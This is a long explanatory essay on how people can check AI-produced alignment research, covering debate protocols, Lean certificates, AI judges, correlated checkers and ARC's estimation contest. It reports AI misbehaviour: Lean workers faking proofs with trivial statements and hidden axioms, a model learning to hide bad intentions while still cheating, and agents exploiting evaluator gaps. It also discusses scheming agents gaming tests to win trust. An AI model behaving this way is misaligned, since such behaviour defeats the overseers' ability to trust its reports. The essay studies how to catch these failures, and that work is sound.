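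The probabilities the network needs are hard to find. If a test result depends on whether the model is scheming and on five assumptions that are each true or false, its table needs probabilities for 64 combinations, and people would have to guess most of them. A single guess can also change the conclusion a lot. In the example of the ten papers, the network gives a 2% chance of scheming if people put the chance that the theory is false at 2%, and a 23% chance if they put it at 30%. That guess then affects the answer much more than the ten tests do. The network also can't account for assumptions that people have left out of it.

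Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well AI agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes people can check. This would at least measure whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent. Success would be more reassuring if the links between the events were hidden, as they often are in alignment research.

A second team could also assess the evidence from the start, without seeing the first team's conclusion. This helps most if the teams use different methods and different AI systems. Requiring agents to find new methods has some effect. Chen and colleagues ran two more experiments in which an AI judge rejected any method it considered insufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 out of 100 on power seeking and from 39 to 64 on sycophancy. The new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In automated audits, the new power-seeking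 method did much better than the usual one, but the new sycophancy method did worse. A different method isn't always better, but if two methods lead to different conclusions, people know they have something to investigate.

The remaining approach is to base the assessment on less evidence, so that there are fewer links to understand. An agent could pick the ten most important papers out of a thousand, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose "compactification", in which an agent would periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the score. People could then check a few studies carefully instead of rushing through a thousand.

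This score measures how well the new studies represent the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If a thousand papers depend on a false theory, new studies that also depend on it will predict their conclusions very well. To reduce the risk that the theory is false, people would have to ask for a study of the theory itself. In the example of the ten papers, a study that lowered the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of scheming from 9% to 1%, which no number of further papers based on the theory could do.

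## Using AI to check AI

People can't check everything that AI systems produce, and several of the procedures described so far give part of the checking to another AI. How much people have to trust that AI depends on its job. It might find a certificate that a simple program checks, point out a flaw that a person can confirm, or decide by itself whether the work is acceptable.

### Certificates and reported flaws

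We don't need to trust an AI to use a certificate it finds, because a sound checking program rejects bad certificates regardless of who supplied them. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested nine language models on proving 341 theorems from advanced mathematics in Lean. When a model finished, the system copied only its proof files into a fresh workspace and discarded the model's other changes. Comparator then checked the proof against the original theorem and definitions, with nanoda as a second checker. Without such precautions, a model could redefine a mathematical object to make the theorem trivial.

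Access to Lean also makes an unreliable AI much more useful. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 in each of three runs when it could test its attempts in Lean, and 4 when it could search and edit files but not run Lean. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 38 with Lean and 1 without it. Lean helped by rejecting the models' mistakes so they could try again, not by making them more honest.

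An AI that points out flaws needs a little more trust. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI's Lean code faithfully translated Lemma 8.6 of its Navier–Stokes paper. In under four minutes, it found the mismatch between four and five extra derivatives and cited the page and the lines of code. Anyone who can read the two passages can confirm the mismatch without trusting the model. But the question named the lemma and mentioned a suspected mistranslation, so the exchange doesn't show that the model would have raised the problem unprompted.

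The trust comes back when the AI reports nothing. Suppose 20% of papers have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer reports 70% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing about a paper, the chance that the paper is flawed falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

That calculation assumes the reviewer is trying to report the flaws it finds. If it deliberately never mentions one kind of flaw, not mentioning it is no evidence that a paper is free of it. Using AI as a critic therefore reduces how much people have to trust it but doesn't remove the need, because they can confirm each flaw it reports but still depend on it to report the flaws it finds.

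### How a weak judge can question a strong prover

Rewarding an AI system for exposing a competing system's mistakes is one way to discourage it from staying silent about them. The idea grew out of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

Suppose a verifier who can't tell red from green holds two balls that are identical except possibly in colour, and a prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier has good evidence of a difference they can't see, and has to trust only that the coin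 was fair and that the prover couldn't see the swap.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a fast verifier can use such questioning to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time. But the problem has to be stated exactly, which rules out most questions about whether an AI is safe.

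Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the exact check with human judgement and adds a second AI. Suppose debater A claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers and debater B says the total is wrong. A has to state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that the two add up to A's total, and B chooses the half it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. If A's total was false, at least one half is false in every round, so a competent B can always trace the error to a single number. If the total was true, A can give true sums in every round, and B won't find an error. Either way, the judge only has to do ten additions and look up one number.

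*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller steps until the dispute is about which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

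Debate works only if the judge answers the last question correctly, the debaters are real opponents, and the honest debater can find the error. If the debaters cooperate, or if both are copies of a model with the same blind spot, neither will mention the error.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater can sometimes know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. B can use a quick standard test to show that the number isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. A divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains one. B knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. B would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to reach the factor.

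This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it can arise even if A doesn't know where the flaw is. In this example the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but a complicated argument about AI safety may have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments. A 2024 protocol avoids it by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, but this gives up much of the advantage of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written down.

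In the newer protocol, a prover called Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither can find a mistake in the probabilities, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one range does, so he gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. To win, Alice has to find a range where 99% is clearly wrong, but on average she can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

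But suppose the number is prime. Then no range contains a factor, and Bob's 99% is off by only one percentage point for each range. Those small errors are enough to change the conclusion from "prime" to "not prime", yet Alice gains almost nothing by exposing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable, and their protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Alice would need a stable argument for the same claim. For example, a programmer might supply enough overlapping tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each test.

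An honest prover with a stable argument can provably win, and an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The estimator's guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument keeps people from getting a useful result but doesn't lead them to accept a false one. These results concern the best available strategies, and developers would still have to train real models to use them.

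The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

### What happened when people tried debate

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers and give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated difficult questions about a text, and the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

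*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) did something similar with language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and use the most convincing one, made the judges more accurate. This is presumably because it is easier to argue well for an answer that the text supports.

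These results are encouraging, but a judge who could read the text would hardly need the debate. A superhuman AI's advantage would lie partly in its reasoning, and nobody can settle a dispute about reasoning with a quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. The models in all these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the exact percentages matter less than this difference between tasks.

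### Putting the judge's answers back together

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate and similar methods can yet handle an overall safety assessment. One of them, Irving, also helped develop the prover-estimator debate protocol, so the objection comes partly from someone who works on debate.

One reason is that these methods assume a single person can answer each small question correctly. A judge can look up a number on a list, but experts may disagree about how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another.

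Their other objection is that the judge's answers about the parts of a question, even if correct, may not settle the whole. Correct answers to the parts are enough in a sum or a logical argument, but often not when the answers are probabilities. For example, if a company's inability and control arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong could be anything from 0% to 10%. The company needs to know that chance, but can't calculate it from the two answers alone, even if the judge is perfect.

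The debaters could argue about it as a separate question, but it is usually harder than the other two because someone has to know which assumptions the two arguments share. The prover-estimator protocol allows for uncertain answers, but it is guaranteed to succeed only for arguments that still hold when those answers change slightly. Nobody has shown that a good argument for an advanced model's safety would meet that condition.

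### When the AI gives the verdict

Sometimes an AI's opinion is the final verdict, and no program or person confirms it. Meta relied heavily on such opinions in its project to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI workers wrote the translations and AI reviewers compared them with the books. AI judges then scored each statement for its faithfulness, the integrity of its proof and the quality of its code. Most of these agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 4,007 statements, 2,855 passed by scoring at least 3 out of 5 on every scale.

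The judges were there because Lean's kernel can't do this job. The instructions to the agents include this example of cheating:

```
theorem bezout_theorem : True := by trivial
```

Bézout's theorem is about the number of points where two curves meet. The Lean theorem has the right name but states only that "True" is true, which the kernel accepts. Other tricks were harder to notice. A worker could assume the result it was supposed to prove, or replace a complicated object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with a much simpler one.

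The researchers tried hard to make the judges strict. A judge that called any difference from the book "significant", for instance, had to fail the statement. A separate program traced which results each theorem relied on and flagged suspicious patterns for the judges. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but the workers hid unproved axioms in subtler ways, much as AlphaEvolve found the gaps in its evaluators.

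To test the AI judges, Rammal and colleagues asked mathematicians who knew Lean to examine one book, on algebraic combinatorics. The experts approved most of it but rejected some results that depended on unproved axioms, and the researchers concluded that the experts and judges broadly agreed. But this book was one of the shortest and only moderately difficult, and the judges had passed 95% of its statements. The agreement is weak evidence that the judges are reliable on books that need long chains of definitions missing from Mathlib, where workers have more reason to cheat.

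The complaints from Lean users were about other books. Jack McCarthy could not find one correct statement in a book with a reported success rate of 56%. In the paper's results, only *Geometry of Manifolds* has that rate, with the judges passing 40 of its 72 statements. If that is the book he meant and he is right, all 40 verdicts were wrong. The complaints show that thousands of AI verdicts can look like a careful review while being badly wrong in places. They don't give an error rate for the whole project, because the critics looked at only a few books and probably chose ones they found suspicious.

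In this arrangement people still have to trust an AI, but a different one. That can be an improvement if they have better evidence about the judge than about the producer, for example from testing the judge against experts on a fair sample of the same work. In the textbook project, the judges and the workers were mostly the same model, and the experts had tested the judges on one book.

In June, Meta (2026) listed working with Lean experts on faithfulness and cheating as one of its next steps. By November, all eight of the project's researchers had helped create AutoformBench, which divides the work differently. Human experts wrote the formal statements. Other experts reviewed them, and so did the researchers, with some help from AI. The models supplied only the proofs, which Lean could check.

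### A second opinion from a similar model

An obvious remedy for an unreliable AI judge is to add another. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

The second checker still helps, but it removes less than half of the errors that the first one missed.

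Adding checkers may help very little if they tend to miss the same errors. For example, the correlation between checkers' misses would be about 0.5 if they all missed the same 5.3% of errors and each missed 5% of the rest at random. Each checker would then miss about 10% of errors. Ten of them together would still miss about 5.3%, while ten independent checkers with the same individual miss rate would miss one in ten billion.

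Language models may miss the same things because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they improve, and that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. A judge with this bias could score an answer highly because it contains the mistake the judge would have made. In Anthropic's August study, Claude models did the research, carried out the audits and watched for cheating, so their blind spots may overlap.

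AutoformBench illustrates how strongly models' failures can coincide. The nine models tested came from five companies and solved about 55% of the tasks on average. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one task that all nine failed, but there were 59. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, and the other eight models together solved only one that it didn't.

These models were failing to prove theorems rather than to notice errors, and much of the overlap in their failures must come from some theorems being harder than others. Checkers' failures could easily overlap for the same reason, since a subtle error is hard for all of them to find. Those failures would be harder to notice, because everyone can see when a model fails to produce a proof, but if nine judges all miss an error, they all approve the work.

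Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the checkers are alike. Eigner and colleagues go further, saying that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a translation is faithful. They also caution that using different kinds of tools may not be enough, since even programs written by separate teams are known to fail together.

People can measure how much two AI checkers' failures overlap by giving both the same 1,000 planted errors. If each misses 100, independent failures would give them about 10 misses in common. If they have 55 in common, the correlation between their failures is 0.5.

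A less accurate checker can then be the better choice. Suppose a person misses 30% of errors, three times as many as the second AI, but independently of the first AI. Together the person and the first AI miss 3% of errors, compared with 5.5% for the two AIs. But if the person only has time to read a fifth of the results, chosen at random, 8.6% of errors get through. They would have to read about two-thirds to do better than the second AI.

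## Directing automated research toward work that can be checked

People can't make every result easy to check, so one strategy is to start AI systems on problems that experiments or proofs can settle, then use the results to build better ways of checking the rest.

### Experiments first

Carlsmith's version has four steps:

1. Automate experimental alignment research until AI systems do it as well as top human experts.
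2. Have those systems run large numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate work that people find hard to judge.
3. Use the methods that succeed to evaluate, and so automate, conceptual research, which experiments and proofs do little to settle.
4. Put all of this research to work on aligning superintelligence.

He starts with experiments because people have a good record of evaluating them. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions but continued to cheat. Other teams can repeat the experiment and see whether other models do the same.

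Most of the strategy's promise lies in the second step. Suppose researchers keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. They then ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, to answer 100 questions about those results with the AI's help. If the physicists answer 30 correctly after a single explanation and 70 after a debate between two copies of the AI, debate has improved their judgement. Automated researchers could propose many variations and screen them using weaker models as judges, although the final tests would still take human time.

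Carlsmith also expects some help from work outside alignment. Companies want AI that can do biology or plan a business, so they have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate such work. But they may automate AI research long before biology, in which case the lessons would come too late to help with alignment.

The strategy requires some conceptual work from the start, since someone has to combine the evidence that the first automated researchers are safe to use. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much AI help. If they can't, they would need help from systems that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Even then, automated experiments might produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down.

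### Turning more of alignment into scores

Leike thinks automated research can go a long way before anyone solves the problem of hard fuzzy tasks. Where a problem has no measure of progress yet, *Alignment is not solved* suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting agents optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. If agents are poor at judging which experiments are worthwhile, they could run many, pick out the most interesting findings and replicate those several times. Leike says such judgements currently take up only a small fraction of his team's research time.

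Leike's optimism rests partly on audit scores. Anthropic's models improved greatly on automated audits between May and November 2025, and some simple additions to their training reduced failures known as agentic misalignment to almost zero. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what the models do. With superhuman models, researchers would be trying to improve a score on a test they couldn't inspect or fully trust.

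Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that training against tests for bad behaviour could produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid a penalty. Such a model might score as well as one that had become trustworthy.

Wen and colleagues, who ran the weak-to-strong experiment, conclude that designing evaluations is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. Their experience supports this. They balanced right and wrong answers at every difficulty level in their coding data, so that a model couldn't use difficulty to guess which were right. But the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which models were more often right. In mathematics, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. These shortcuts made the weak teacher unnecessary, so the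 researchers let the agents optimise only on the chat data.

If agents can propose methods and run experiments, people have more time to design tests like these. But deciding whether a test measures the right thing is itself a fuzzy task, so the work left to people is some of the hardest to check.

Wen and colleagues also claim that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would allow progress on problems that have no score. Human judgements of conceptual arguments could serve as the weak teacher's labels, and the method would bring out the stronger model's better judgement despite errors in those labels. The agents' methods are not that general, since some failed to transfer to code or to a production model. A general method would also have to handle mistakes that nearly all human judges share.

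### Stating the goal mathematically

Theoretical research can also produce checkable work in the form of theorems that mathematicians or Lean can check, like the guarantees for the prover-estimator protocol. The UK's AI Security Institute supports research on the theory of oversight and learning through its Alignment Project. A theorem about learning might state when a model that does well on easy tasks will also do well on hard ones. Engineers would still need experiments to test whether real models meet the theorem's assumptions.

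The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to understand why a neural network behaves as it does, and is trying to turn that aim into mathematics. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes its move to the more concrete goal of outperforming random testing at understanding a network's outputs.

Suppose a network has one input, which follows a standard bell curve, and fails whenever the input is greater than 6. A million random tests would almost certainly find no failures. Someone who read this rule from the network's weights could calculate that it fails on about one in a billion inputs.

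ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate such quantities at least as well as sampling does, on average over random weights. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

The word "mechanistic" still lacks a precise definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 530 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimate might start from a presumption of 50% and correct it only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.000003%.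 This estimate is better if the presumption is right, but it could be terrible if the numbers have a pattern nobody has noticed.

For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates the average, spread and shape of each layer's activity from the layer before. Anyone can check these estimates by running the network on a very large number of inputs. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a trained AI would behave catastrophically, then train the AI to reduce that estimate. Such behaviour would be too rare for sampling to confirm the estimate, so people would have to trust the method based on its record on quantities they can sample and their understanding of why it works.

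A trained network also has structure that a random one lacks. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure. Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is an advantage of working on a precise technical claim.

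### A contest that sampling led

In 2026 ARC turned part of its agenda into a public contest. Each entry is an algorithm that receives a network's random weights and estimates the network's average output within a fixed computing budget. Entries with lower error score better. ARC encouraged people to use language models as much as they liked, partly to see how much progress AI could make on such a problem. It allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling.

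After the first phase closed in August, a contestant surveyed the published methods with an AI's help (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*). The leading methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, which is still a form of sampling. Four teams had independently built the same type of 66,048-input set. On one group of networks, a team's new mechanistic method had almost eight times the squared error of sampling with this type of set. The team did better when it used a mechanistic estimate of the early layers to correct its samples, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

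The organisers removed the top two entries, whose accuracy no published method could explain. Another contestant reported a fault in the program that counted computation, which allowed about twice as much sampling as intended. The new leader had not published a method, so the survey can't be used to determine how the best entry worked.

Critics of scored research worry that a score can leave out the part of a problem that matters, and this contest seems to be an example. Better sampling reduces the error in an estimated average but does little to find a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. The result might also mean that mechanistic methods are weaker than ARC expected on networks of this size. ARC might have taken much longer to discover either problem without a score that outsiders could compete on.

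The contest also has a prize, judged by people, for the method that most improves ARC's understanding. It is worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges are less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by language models.

The networks in the second phase have 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers, compared with 256 units and 32 layers in the first. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets a deadline of 17 October and tightens the rules on what code may do. In jamesrahenry's measurements, a simple mechanistic method and plain sampling did about equally well on networks shaped like those in the first phase, but the mechanistic method did better on wide, shallow ones. The new score may therefore favour the methods ARC wants,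 although careful sampling could still win.

### The parts without a score

Research effort may also drift towards whatever people can measure. ARC's agenda shows some signs of this. One of its aims is to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold. Another is to define what an AI should be aligned to, such as making the world better by its user's standards rather than merely persuading the user that it has done so. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, partly because few people know enough about both ARC's methods and alignment in general to work on it.

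Wen and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that handing well-defined problems to AI should free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. This will work only if checking the AI's results doesn't use up the time saved, and if companies let researchers spend that time on work with no score to report.

People can also prevent some of the drift within a scored problem. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine agents the same open instructions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction kept their ideas more varied and led to better scores.

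### Will the skill carry over?

People would like AI systems trained on checkable problems to help with vague ones too. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task the "training proxy" and the task people care about the "true task". For this training to help, success on the proxy must correlate with success on the true task, and both the correlation and the success must continue in real use. The researchers are less worried about the move to real use, because developers can keep training on new data. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure how well a skill transfers to a task they can't score.

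A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argues that skills may carry over less well as AI improves. People write both proofs and explanations of them, so a model can learn from these examples what a good explanation looks like. Once AI systems go beyond human research, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on which explanations people prefer. Carlsmith argues that an AI trained only on crisp tasks may have to become much more powerful before its abilities extend to vague ones, and by then it may be more likely to scheme.

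Wen and colleagues propose legibility training but do not test it. The reward could depend on what readers can do after reading an explanation, so that agents don't just learn to sound clear. Suppose an agent explains its training method, and readers predict whether removing each of ten components will lower the score. If they get five right before reading the explanation and nine afterwards, they have probably learned something true about the method. The predictions are checked by experiment, so an explanation that is merely persuasive would get no reward. But this works only for explanations that lead to testable predictions, and many conceptual arguments don't.

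Another response is to use finished research as a source of test questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on different proxies, then testing them on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so researchers could test them on more problems. Researchers could also give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a finished project, then compare how well the agent and a human continue the work.

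The most informative questions would be those that experts got wrong at the time. Suppose there are 200 yes-or-no questions from finished research, and most experts were originally right about 140 and wrong about 60. An agent that has learned only to agree with experts gets those 140 right and the other 60 wrong. Another agent also gets 140 right, but 40 of them are questions that the experts got wrong. Those 40 answers show judgement that the agent could not have learned by copying expert opinion.

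Before each test, researchers could use the agents' scores on checkable tasks to forecast which agents will do best on the finished research. If the forecasts held up in several fields and over several generations of models, including on questions where experts had been wrong, that would be good evidence that skills carry over and a reason to give some weight to an agent's judgement on similar open questions. But the finished questions may be easier than the open ones, since somebody managed to answer them, and a scheming agent could still answer them well to gain people's trust.
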